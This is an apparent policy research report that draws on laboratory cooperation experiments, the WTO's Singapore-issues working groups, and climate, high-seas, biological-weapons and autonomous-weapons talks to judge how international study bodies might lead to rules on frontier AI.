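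Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, which is encouraging for big international meetings, though large laboratory groups are still far smaller than a UN plenary.

In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) examined why face-to-face communication increases cooperation. It raised cooperation by 56 percentage points in their experiment, and they attribute roughly 74% of the increase to players judging how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. Promises and a feeling of closeness evidently mattered less. This makes the result harder to apply to diplomacy. A student's face may show what that student will do, but an envoy's face shows less about what a president will do next year, and envoys are practised at hiding their reactions.

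### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment in which groups could avoid a disaster by contributing enough to a common pot. The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pot fell short of a threshold, the disaster occurred and every player lost a larger sum.

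Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution. All players saw the proposals and pledges and knew they were non-binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For others, a computerised wheel set the threshold after the game, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. The loss was €15 in half the groups, and the wheel set it between €10 and €20 in the rest.

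| What the players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed more and pledged slightly more than players who knew it, but contributed about half as much. Between 75% and 82% of them gave less than they had pledged. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed to reach it each did so because one player broke a pledge.

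The incentives explain the difference. Suppose that the threshold is 150 and the nine others give 15 chips each. The tenth player can complete the total for €6, which avoids a loss of €15 and earns a small return. Keeping the pledge is in that player's own interest, so the others can believe it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, the buyer of a €1 chip gets back €0.20. The group as a whole gets €2, so every player has a reason to encourage the others to buy chips.

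Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have that effect. This suggests that a study body should concentrate on finding out where the danger begins, even if it cannot say how bad the harm would be. Its answer might not need to be precise. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups do well when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and badly when it is wide, and that the change between the two is fairly sharp. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes earlier experiments as showing that an uncertain threshold is also better than none.

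The range of possible thresholds for disaster is wide for frontier AI. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare would begin to regulate models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a ten-thousandfold difference. Their sponsors chose these numbers as practical triggers for oversight, not as estimates of where disaster starts, but the spread suggests that nobody knows where that is. Joint research might narrow the range, though Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science can remove much of the uncertainty about climate thresholds, and AI may be no easier.

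The 2012 experiment cannot measure the effect of talking, because every group made proposals and pledges. It shows that players used the same kind of talk to coordinate in one situation and to press others to pay in another.

### Reviews, grades and weak pledges

Many proposals for AI would have governments or developers state what they intend to do and then let others comment on their record. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this arrangement with 195 students in groups of five. The players chose a group target, made individual pledges and contributed in two rounds. A group could be sure of avoiding a loss of €20 per player only if every member contributed everything. In three of the four versions, players also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending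 on the version, they graded after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end.

Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. Contributions increased most when players knew they would receive grades at the end. Those groups gave 19% more on average than groups without grades, and the average chance of disaster fell from 84% to 62%. But with only ten groups in each version, a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if grading had no effect (P = .112). Grading at the other two points had no detectable effect on contributions.

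The grades players gave each other show how quickly they learned to discount pledges. When they had seen only pledges, they gave better grades to those who promised more. Once they had seen the first contributions, pledges no longer affected the grades. At the end of the game, a high pledge lowered a player's grade for any given contribution, because it made the shortfall bigger. Players could judge each other this way because they saw exactly what everyone had given. Governments rarely see each other's AI work this clearly, much of which takes place inside companies.

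Voluntary agreements failed in a different way in a newer experiment, *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025). In it, 371 participants in Singapore played online in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, every player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units. Producing more earned a player more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out the round's earnings. Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, while the group would do best if each produced 19.2.

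After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make pledges, vote on them and decide individually whether to join the resulting agreement. Participation was 85% and compliance 90%, but production averaged 23.6 units, compared with 23.5 in groups that had no agreement. Only a third of the pledges were below what the player had already been producing, so most players could keep their pledges without cutting production.

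Del Ponte and colleagues also tried fining players who exceeded their pledges. Compliance rose to 98%, but the share of ambitious pledges fell from 33% to 19%. Neither the fines nor letting players rate each other, with a tree planted in the winner's name, reduced production. Players kept their promises because the promises were weak, which is close to what Downs and colleagues had suspected of real agreements.

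The pledge experiments and Balliet's results are compatible because they involve different kinds of communication. Open conversation, especially face to face, changed what people did, but stating a number through a computer mostly changed only what they said, if it changed anything. In their survey of earlier work, Del Ponte and colleagues likewise find that non-binding pledges mostly failed to raise contributions, while free-form communication helped. In official dialogues, prepared statements and voluntary commitments resemble the pledges, and a long private discussion between two delegations is closer to the conversations that changed behavior.

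### From students to governments

Students are the usual subjects in this research. Of the 20 related experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg list, 19 used students. In their 2012 game with a known threshold and loss, each player would have left with €32.50 if everyone gave 15 chips and with €16 if nobody gave any. The Singapore participants earned about US$8 on average for half an hour.

The small stakes probably matter less than the ways the players differed from delegates and states. The players decided for themselves and answered to nobody, while a delegate follows instructions from ministers who may lose the next election. The players were also equals, with the same chips and the same possible losses, and nobody gained by letting the others fall behind. States that compete over AI do hope to gain in that way. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a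 government in the lead may value its lead more than it fears the danger. An experiment without that temptation is likely to make cooperation look easier than it is.

Governments, however, have advantages that the students lacked. They meet for years, can offer each other favours on other issues and can investigate whether a promise is sincere. Barrett and Dannenberg's players met once, identified by the letters A to J, and had no way to rebuild trust after a bad result.

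The comparisons between versions of a game are therefore more useful than the exact numbers. It would be unreasonable to expect an AI dialogue to raise cooperation by 56 percentage points. The finding about uncertain thresholds is more reliable because it follows from incentives that both governments and students can face, and the weak pledges in Singapore resemble many in climate policy.

These games also measure contributions, whereas the members of a dialogue must first decide whether to keep talking or start writing binding rules. The closest laboratory counterpart is a group that can vote to penalise its own members. Del Ponte and colleagues describe two experiments in which such groups contributed more once the penalties were high enough to make free-riding unprofitable. In one, by Cherry and McEvoy, the agreement took effect only if every player joined, so a single refusal could block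 it, as under explicit consensus.

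## The WTO working groups of 1996 to 2004

The WTO's working groups on investment and competition policy are the closest precedent for a study body whose work is explicitly barred from leading automatically to negotiations. At their 1996 meeting in Singapore, ministers also took up transparency in government procurement and trade facilitation, which means making customs procedures simpler and faster. Diplomats came to call the four subjects the Singapore issues. In 2004, WTO members agreed to negotiate on trade facilitation and dropped the other three. The same governments handled all four over the same years, so comparing them gives some idea of why only some studies lead to rules.

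### Who wanted the new subjects

Competition policy, which Americans call antitrust, covers laws against cartels, abuses by dominant companies and mergers that leave too few rivals. The European Union, supported by Canada and Japan, wanted WTO rules on it. The EU argued that companies can privately undo a trade agreement, for example by agreeing among themselves to keep imports out after their government removes a tariff. Bradford (2010), in *When the WTO Works, and How It Fails*, points out that more countries were adopting competition laws on the European model than on the American one, and that the EU also saw the WTO as a way to make its model the global standard.

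Developing countries had raised competition policy before the EU did. *WTO Study on Competition Policy to Continue* (Raghavan 1998), an article in a Geneva newsletter sympathetic to those countries, traces the subject to the Marrakesh meeting that closed the previous trade round in 1994. Rich countries wanted to limit the conditions that governments could impose on foreign investors. Developing countries replied that they needed those conditions because multinationals behaved anti-competitively, so any new rules for governments should come with rules for multinationals. The EU's later proposal offered little to restrain multinationals. It would mainly have required countries to cooperate with each other and adopt competition laws, which many developing countries had lacked until the 1990s.

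The United States opposed binding competition rules in the WTO but wanted rules on transparent procurement. A study was about the most that all these governments could accept. The EU got its subjects onto the WTO's agenda, but anything further required explicit consensus, so opponents could block it. However, the ministers did not treat the four subjects alike.

| Subject | Instruction in 1996 | Where members discussed it | Decision in 2004 |
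|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Examine its relationship with trade | New working group | Drop it |
| Competition policy | Study issues raised by members and identify areas for further consideration | New working group | Drop it |
| Government procurement | Study transparency, then develop elements for an agreement | New working group | Drop it |
| Trade facilitation | Explore simpler trade procedures and assess the scope for rules | Existing council on trade in goods | Open negotiations |

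Procurement had the instruction closest to a negotiating mandate. If founding texts decided what happens to a subject, it should have gone furthest.

### The competition group at work

In April 1997 the WTO's General Council formally set up the three groups and named their chairs. Frédéric Jenny, a French economist, led the competition group throughout its active life. He already chaired the competition committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to Third World Network's *WTO Sets Up Working Groups on New Issues* (1997), the Council wrote no detailed terms of reference because the wording of the Singapore declaration had been so controversial. Each group had to work out its programme from the declaration.

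The argument over scope therefore moved to the competition group's first substantive meeting, on 7 and 8 July. The United States and the EU still did not want to discuss anti-dumping duties, while Japan and Hong Kong did. In its submission, India (1997) stressed the growing international reach of transnational firms' commercial practices. Jenny had spent the previous week consulting delegations informally, and he produced a checklist with four headings:

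- how the aims and instruments of trade policy and competition policy relate to each other and to development;
- existing national laws, WTO provisions and international agreements;
- how trade and competition policy affect each other;
- areas that might merit further consideration in the WTO.

The checklist did not name anti-dumping, but its third heading included "the impact of trade policy on competition". *Competition group has work programme of sorts* (Raghavan, 1997) reports that developing-country sources expected to raise anti-dumping there. The members "took note" of the checklist without adopting it. This started the work but left the dispute unresolved, and it resurfaced seventeen months later.

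Governments bargained quite hard over the group's future when its two-year review fell due in December 1998, even though it could not bind them to anything. The United States, supported by the EU and Mexico, tried to confine the group to the conduct of private companies. Raghavan reports that at one stage it looked as if the United States might withhold consensus. Some developing countries meanwhile insisted that the investment and competition groups should either both continue or both end. The United States gave way, and the members agreed to continue their "educative work", paying more attention to WTO principles such as non-discrimination, cooperation between governments, and how competition policy could help trade. They added that this was without prejudice to any later decision.

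Developing countries also took an active part in the working group. In *The Work of the WTO Working Group*, notes for a 1999 talk, the WTO official Otten counts 116 national submissions over eight meetings, half of them from developing countries. The group's 1998 report tried to establish consensus only on future work, but it identified practices that harm trade, such as import cartels, which keep foreign goods out, and export cartels, whose effects differ from one country to another. It also recorded broad support for the view that competition law and open trade reinforce each other when governments apply the law properly.

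Members agreed much less on what the WTO should do about any of this. By April 1999 they were discussing options ranging from more education to a legally binding agreement. One was a "soft" negotiating mandate, under which they would study the matter further and negotiate if they then thought it appropriate. Ministers could have chosen among these options in Seattle that December, but their meeting failed to launch a trade round. Damro (2012), in *Destructive Issue Linkages*, cites the view that the Singapore issues had by then become a symbol for poorer members, who were angry about delays in carrying out the previous round's agreements. The competition group continued to meet and report every year.

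### From Doha to Cancún

In November 2001 ministers launched a round of trade negotiations in Doha. They recognised "the case for a multilateral framework" on competition and agreed that negotiations on it would take place after their next conference. Those negotiations would be on the basis of a decision, by explicit consensus, on "modalities", meaning the terms of the negotiations. Ministers used the same formula for all four Singapore issues.

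The EU could read this as an agreement to negotiate, with only the terms left to settle. India read it as leaving every member free to refuse, and withheld its agreement until the conference's chair, Youssef Kamal of Qatar, stated that a member could prevent negotiations by not joining the consensus on modalities. Members kept their veto, but it was more awkward to use because an opponent now had to block negotiations that its own ministers had announced.

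The competition group's work changed too. In 2002 it held four formal meetings, mostly about what an agreement might contain. The topics were transparency, non-discrimination, fair procedures, voluntary cooperation, help for poorer countries, and "hard-core" cartels, in which firms secretly fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets. The WTO's *Report (2002) of the Working Group* (2002) shows how specific the discussion became. In September nine members submitted papers on the general principles. One suggestion was for governments to notify the WTO of competition decisions that set a precedent. One objection was that this could cover practically every published American court decision on competition, including those in private lawsuits. Supporters replied that a lighter arrangement could surely be found, perhaps a shared database.

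According to the same report, some members wanted developing countries to have a realistic assessment of costs and benefits before ministers decided on modalities. But nobody could make such an assessment without a good idea of the specific obligations in a possible agreement. To identify those obligations, members would have had to do much of the drafting, which opponents did not want to start. A study body with no authority to draft can easily stall at this point.

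An independent office can help by estimating the cost of a hypothetical text. The members asked for something like this in July 2002, and the secretariat circulated a preliminary version the following February. The final version, the WTO's *Study on Issues Relating to a Possible Multilateral Framework on Competition Policy* (2003), is dated 19 May 2003. The group's last meeting began a week later, and the ministers met in Cancún less than four months after that. This was very late for a small delegation that had to consult several ministries at home.

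At the last meeting, Nigeria's representative gave the fullest account of developing countries' concerns. Damro's summary of them includes twelve matters for clarification. Members still wanted to know how the rules would affect their industrial policies, what would happen to a country that broke them, and whether the WTO was the right place for them. Martin Khor, whom Damro cites, reported that even more developing countries than usual said that the group needed more time and that negotiations could not proceed.

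There is little sign that six years of active participation softened this opposition. The EU moved much further. It had wanted competition decisions to be subject to the WTO's binding dispute settlement, which the United States rejected. The draft that ministers received on 31 August 2003 would instead have opened negotiations on voluntary cooperation. Individual decisions would have been safe from challenge, and the draft included a possible system of peer review, as well as exemptions and transition periods for poorer countries. The discussions may have helped produce this milder proposal, but they did not produce a majority willing to negotiate, let alone a consensus.

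The draft gave ministers two options in square brackets. They could start negotiations, or they could decide that the situation provided no basis for them and send the subject back for clarification. EU governments had decided in July to insist on negotiating all four Singapore issues, but in Cancún that September their trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, indicated that he could give up two of them, investment and competition. The conference still collapsed, though it might have done so even without the dispute over the Singapore issues, because members were also deeply divided over agriculture.

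On 1 August 2004 the General Council removed investment, competition and procurement from the round's programme and ruled out any work towards negotiations on them in the WTO while the round lasted. In the same decision the members opened negotiations on trade facilitation by explicit consensus. There were 147 of them, so the rule is not impossible to satisfy in a large body. (If each had independently had a 2% chance of blocking, they would have succeeded about one time in twenty.)

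The competition group stopped its work after that decision, although the decision neither abolished it nor barred it from studying. Ten years later, the WTO web page *Interaction between Trade and Competition Policy* still described the group as "currently inactive", which makes it a dormant body. Few governments seem to have attended only to learn about the subject.

### Why only trade facilitation survived

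One explanation for the failure of the competition talks is that the EU packaged competition with the other Singapore issues, a link Damro distinguishes from the one the EU made between competition and trade policy. The package multiplied the work for small delegations and gave opponents of any one subject a reason to block them all. Damro concludes, however, that competition would not have got through alone. Developing countries had objected specifically to competition in May 2003, and when the General Council considered the subjects separately, only trade facilitation survived.

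The conclusion is persuasive, but the evidence is weaker than Damro suggests by comparing the case to a natural experiment. Both links applied to competition until Cancún, so there is no earlier period in which only one applied. By the time the members separated the subjects, a failed conference may already have hardened their positions. An offer in 2001 to treat competition on its own might have been more welcome.

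Distrust played a part. Jenny, the group's former chair, recalls in *Competition and Competition Policy in a Globalised World* that some people in developing countries saw the European proposal as a Trojan horse for big business. Bradford describes how the United States and the EU closed the previous round by leaving the old trade agreement and ending their obligations to any country that refused the entire new package. That package included rules on patents and copyright that many developing countries had resisted for years. Governments that had just been through this had good reason to be suspicious of a study mandate. Distrust made agreement harder on all four subjects, but it didn't make agreement impossible on any of them. Many of the same governments were also wary of trade facilitation and eventually agreed to it.

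Bradford puts more weight on the United States. The patent and copyright rules had the support of the United States, the EU and Japan, and of drug, film and software companies that lobbied for them together. The winners and losers were also fairly clear in advance, so negotiators could work out what to offer the losers. None of this was true of WTO competition rules. Hardly any companies wanted them, and in July 2001 the EU blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell that the American authorities had cleared with conditions. Bradford argues that developing countries find it easier to block a proposal when the great powers disagree about it.

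Damro sees the United States as an unreliable partner for the EU rather than an active opponent. The two accounts are compatible, because the American government might have overcome poorer countries' objections if it had been determined to, but if it was reluctant, it could let those countries do the objecting. American reluctance cannot fully explain what happened to the Singapore issues, though, because the United States wanted rules on transparent procurement and members dropped that subject too.

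The simplest explanation is that investment, competition and procurement were harder to agree on than trade facilitation. Trade facilitation built on three articles of the 1947 trade agreement, and nearly every country gains when goods clear customs faster. Rules on the other subjects would have limited policies that governments use to help local companies. Rich countries couldn't agree on investment even among themselves. OECD members spent three years negotiating an investment treaty before giving up in 1998. In 2023 more than 100 WTO members finished a text on investment, but it left out market access and investor protection and dealt mainly with simplifying procedures, much as trade facilitation does.

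This explanation fits the outcomes better than the others do, though any subject can be called hard after negotiations on it have failed. Trade facilitation did not look especially easy in 1999, when the draft for Seattle still had competing wordings in brackets on whether to create a new framework or strengthen the existing rules. By 2004 members had added help for poorer countries to the plan. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, concluded in 2013, lets developing countries decide when to apply many of its provisions and make some of them conditional on receiving assistance. The Cancún draft on competition had also offered assistance and extra time, so these offers alone probably don't explain why members reached agreement on trade facilitation.

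### Did shared understanding matter?

Wolfe (2010) offers another explanation in *Endogenous Learning and Consensual Understanding in Multilateral Negotiations*, which is that governments cannot bargain over something until they understand it in the same way, and that they reach that understanding largely by arguing with each other. They can understand it in the same way without agreeing on what to do. Two governments might both think that a subsidy lowers the world price of wheat, for example, but disagree about whether to abolish it. Wolfe calls this shared view consensual understanding and distinguishes it from learning new facts or finding out what the other side wants.

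To test the idea, Wolfe judged where ten issues from the Doha round stood after ministers met in July 2008. He classed each as open, converging (the debate had narrowed), stable (members agreed on a range of options) or closed, and found none closed. He also judged whether members shared an understanding of each issue. His evidence came from draft texts, submissions, press reports and confidential interviews with more than 50 senior officials and ambassadors over the course of the round.

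| Did members share an understanding? | Open | Converging | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (6 issues) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No (4 issues) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Trade facilitation was among the issues that members understood and were converging on. The open issues were fishing subsidies, a formula for opening trade in services, and a safeguard against surges in farm imports. If understanding and progress were unrelated, all three would fall in the bottom row only about one time in 30.

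The pattern is less impressive than it looks, because Wolfe judged both understanding and progress himself, partly from the same evidence. He took competing wordings in a draft as a sign that members didn't share an understanding, but they are also a sign of little progress. As he acknowledges, a government may understand an issue and still hold out for a concession elsewhere. Some of his classifications are also debatable. He lists "sensitive" farm products, which get smaller tariff cuts, as an issue that members understood, yet writes that they had no shared view of how the exemptions for such products would affect policy. If that issue moves to the bottom row, the probability of the pattern arising by chance rises to one in 12.

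Wolfe remarks that no consensual understanding of investment, competition or procurement was in sight when members gave them up, but he does not classify these three issues. In his account, understanding makes agreement possible but does not guarantee it.

His account of trade facilitation is more useful here than the correlation. Developing countries needed years of repeated discussion to see a new agreement as useful, and much of that discussion took place after negotiations had begun in 2004. Four years into the negotiations, members seemed comfortable with the concepts but had not started drafting a legal text, which they produced only by the end of 2009. On competition policy, members tried to reach an understanding first and never began negotiating. The two subjects differ too much for this comparison to prove that people learn faster by negotiating than by studying a problem, but it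 is evidence against the assumption that study has to come first. Officials have more reason to find out exactly what burdens a rule would place on their country when they may soon have to follow it.

### What continued outside the WTO

The United States preferred to handle competition policy through voluntary cooperation between enforcement authorities. In October 2001, a few weeks before the Doha conference, officials from 14 jurisdictions launched the International Competition Network, which now includes well over 100 competition agencies. Its members develop recommended practices in areas such as merger review, and each agency decides whether to follow them. Trade ministries have no formal role, and nobody can bring a case against a country that ignores the recommendations.

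The network started almost three years before WTO members ended the group's work, so it did not grow out of the group's failure, though it may have contributed to it. Bradford lists other ways to cooperate among the reasons a WTO competition agreement had little to offer. Governments could get their competition agencies to work together without a treaty. The United Nations and the OECD also had voluntary guidelines on anti-competitive practices, and both kept working on the subject.

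Jenny notes that rich countries are reluctant to sign cooperation agreements with small developing countries, because they expect to bear the costs while the other side gets most of the benefits. More complaints would concern companies based in rich countries than companies based in small developing ones. A binding agreement might have obliged rich countries' authorities to help, though the one proposed at Cancún was itself about voluntary cooperation.

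Opinions changed after the group stopped meeting. According to Jenny, many developing countries that had no competition law in the early 2000s have since adopted one, and their distrust of the subject has largely faded. He is hardly a neutral witness, and he was writing in a tribute to Pradeep Mehta, an Indian campaigner who had supported the WTO talks. But he attributes the change to causes other than his own group: trade agreements with competition clauses, research on what international cartels cost poor countries, foreign takeovers of privatised industries, and the training and advocacy of Mehta's organisation.

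The group may have helped by giving officials a vocabulary and contacts. Its meetings also came with practical support, such as the seminars in Panama, Tunis, Hong Kong and Odessa covered in *Closer Multilateral Cooperation on Competition Policy* (2002), a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. No one can say how many of the later laws would have passed without any of this. The change of mind did not revive the WTO negotiations. The group was dormant by then, so governments that now supported the idea had no meeting at which to say so.

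### How far the case applies to frontier AI

AI dialogues face almost the same problem of estimating costs. A government can't estimate what a rule on testing frontier models would cost until someone drafts one that specifies which tests are required, on which models, and the consequences of failing. An AI dialogue could avoid the competition group's difficulty by asking its secretariat or a panel of experts, years before a decision is due, to draft sample rules that no member has to accept.

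Disputes over scope are likely to recur too, as the exclusion of military uses from the UN Global Dialogue suggests. Jenny handled the dispute over anti-dumping by choosing a heading vague enough for everyone to accept, which let delegates discuss the subject but did not bring them closer to a rule on it.

The institute network looks much like the International Competition Network, since specialists in both cooperate without binding their governments. But competition agencies can usually fine companies or challenge their mergers, so once an agency adopts a recommended practice, it can immediately change how the agency treats a company. Most AI institutes have no such powers and depend on developers to cooperate.

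Time matters more in AI than it did in competition policy. The practices on Jenny's 1997 checklist were still the right ones to discuss in 2003, and a country that blocked negotiations could expect cartels to do roughly the same harm the next year. Frontier models change so much in six years that a study would need constant revision to stay useful, and the harm from waiting is much harder to predict.

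WTO members could also offer concessions, such as lower tariffs, to a country that accepted an unwelcome rule. Participants in the UN Global Dialogue have nothing comparable to offer each other. Washington and Beijing can draw on their parallel trade consultations, though the Singapore issues show that linking subjects can also give governments more reasons to refuse.

Education was never likely to change the American position on competition, because the United States had been enforcing antitrust law since 1890 and knew the subject as well as any other participant. It objected to binding rules in the WTO. Discussions of frontier AI may well help governments that have little expertise of their own, but the United States and China already have most of the leading developers and many of the best-informed officials. If either of them opposes binding rules, a lack of information will probably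 not be the reason.

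## Four other study bodies: climate, the high seas, biological weapons and autonomous weapons

The WTO's groups on investment and competition never led to negotiations. In other fields, a study body on climate change and another on marine life in the high seas each preceded a treaty, and in November 2026 governments agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons after twelve years of expert talks. The meetings on biological weapons have gone on longer than any of these without producing a mandate to negotiate.

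### Climate, 2005 to 2007

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, gave rich countries targets that ran only until 2012, so governments meeting in Montreal in December 2005 had to discuss what would come next. The United States had refused to ratify the protocol, and President George W. Bush's administration didn't want talks on new commitments under any name. Its chief negotiator walked out of a late-night session because the proposed dialogue looked too much like a negotiation. The United States accepted the dialogue once the text ruled out negotiations.

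The other governments could give way on the wording because the protocol's members set up a separate group at the same conference to negotiate their own next targets without the United States.

The dialogue's facilitators, Howard Bamsey of Australia and Sandea de Wet of South Africa, ran four workshops open to all parties to the climate convention between May 2006 and August 2007. Delegates from developing countries could describe what they might do about their emissions without anyone treating it as a negotiating offer.

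The facilitators reported to the Bali conference in December 2007, where governments decided to negotiate an "agreed outcome" on long-term cooperation by 2009. On the last day, the US delegation rejected the final text and was booed. It accepted the text soon after a delegate from Papua New Guinea told it to lead or get out of the way.

Since Montreal, the UN's panel of climate scientists had published a major assessment and won a share of the Nobel Peace Prize, and Australia's new government had just ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The workshops probably helped to keep the United States involved, but it is hard to credit them with more. The negotiations then missed their deadline when governments failed to agree on a treaty in Copenhagen in 2009. Governments adopted a new mandate in Durban in 2011 and concluded the Paris Agreement in December 2015.

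### Life in the high seas, 2006 to 2015

Nearly two thirds of the ocean lies outside any country's waters. The UN's 1982 convention on the law of the sea has few rules for protecting life there and none on genetic material from deep-sea organisms, which hardly anyone was collecting when diplomats wrote the convention. The European Union wanted a new agreement that would allow marine reserves on the high seas. Developing countries cared more about getting a share of the profits from any drugs companies made with the genetic material. The United States, Japan, Russia and several others thought the existing rules were enough if governments applied them. These camps didn't agree on what the problem was, so in 2004 the UN General Assembly asked a working group to study it.

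Every UN member could take part, including the United States, which has never joined the 1982 convention. The Assembly set the topics, and two co-chairs ran the meetings. The group met nine times between February 2006 and January 2015.

Little changed for the first five years. In 2011 the EU and the developing countries combined their demands into a package of four subjects: genetic resources and the sharing of their benefits, marine reserves, environmental impact assessments, and help with technology. Packaging subjects together had given the EU's opponents in the WTO more reasons to refuse. The approach worked better here because each partner wanted a different part of the package and needed the other's support to get it.

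Supporters of a treaty tried to open negotiations at the UN's Rio conference on sustainable development in June 2012. The United States, Russia, Japan and Canada resisted, and the conference agreed only that the Assembly would decide by September 2015 whether to negotiate. In January 2015 the working group agreed by consensus to recommend a binding agreement, and the Assembly accepted this in June. A preparatory committee then spent two years discussing what a draft might contain, and governments began negotiating at a conference in September 2018. They adopted the treaty in June 2023, after the pandemic had delayed them by two years, and it came into force in January 2026.

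Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that study can prepare a negotiation. The working group produced the package, whose subjects became the four main parts of the treaty. But the group took more than nine years from its first meeting to reach a decision to have a treaty at all.

### Biological weapons since 2003

With biological weapons, governments negotiated first and studied afterwards. The 1972 convention bans the weapons but does not provide for inspections, so in 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol on verification. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defence research. On the last day of a review conference that December, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the other parties suspended the meeting for a year.

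When the parties returned, they settled for short annual meetings from 2003 to 2005 to discuss topics such as national laws, the security of dangerous microbes and codes of conduct for scientists, but not verification. All parties could attend, and the review conference had fixed the topics in advance, but the meetings could not take decisions. The parties renewed the arrangement several times with new topics. Officials compared their laws and laboratory rules, and from 2006 a small support unit managed the papers and contacts. This work was useful but did not bring the parties closer to a verification agreement.

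In 2022 a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to develop measures on seven topics, including compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said this broke "a 21-year-old deadlock". The group may consider legally binding measures, but it can only recommend them.

The group has had trouble finishing its work. Its seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, called another session for February. The parties made room for it by cutting the August session from two weeks to one, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By then delegates had spent 50 working days on the substance.

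Meyer's drafts mark text in green if delegates have agreed to it in a formal session and in yellow if they have agreed only informally. On the first day in August he tried to turn the yellow text green, which had been fairly easy at earlier sessions. This time several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted informally. Meyer adjourned early and told everybody to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

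The week went better after that, and by the end 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group may be further from success than it looks, because delegates have accepted each green paragraph only on the assumption that they will agree on the whole report. A dispute over one of the remaining paragraphs could therefore undo the rest. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls on biological materials and equipment as especially contested. Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections. In August the United States also questioned a reference to legally binding measures and objected to letting donors that are not parties, such as the EU, pay into a trust fund.

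The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Bencini warned in August that if the group fails, "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks many governments would refuse to pay for another four years of the process. He has heard individual delegates wonder about moving to another forum.

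If the group succeeds, the 2027 review conference could create a body to review scientific developments and another to organise help for poorer countries. The section on verification mostly lists what further discussions should cover, so even a good result in December would leave verification under study, a quarter of a century after the negotiations stopped. Research has advanced in the meantime, and Meyer opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

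### Autonomous weapons since 2014

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person's approval. Few existed when governments first discussed them in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Governments had no agreed definition on which to base negotiations. A few days of informal expert talks required little of governments, and the main military powers had little reason to refuse them. The convention's parties, now 128, set the mandate by consensus at their annual meetings, and the diplomats who chaired the talks prepared the papers. The Red Cross and campaign groups took part as observers.

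At their 2016 review conference, the parties replaced the informal talks with a formal group of governmental experts, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). By the next review conference, in December 2021, a majority wanted to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing it. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which few others wanted. The parties instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" during ten days in 2022, if there was enough money.

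In 2023 they gave the group a more specific task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus by 2026, without prejudging the instrument's nature. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) dismissed this as a long-winded way of saying that the group would keep gathering ideas. The campaigners underestimated the task, because the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, compiled the elements in a draft that he revised after each session, and governments could now declare that they were ready to negotiate on a particular text. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of governments that had declared this rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week at the March 2026 session. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of all parties.

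According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The 2025 annual meeting of the parties, which oversees the group, lasted 31 minutes and mostly set dates, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out campaigners' demand for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*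 reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

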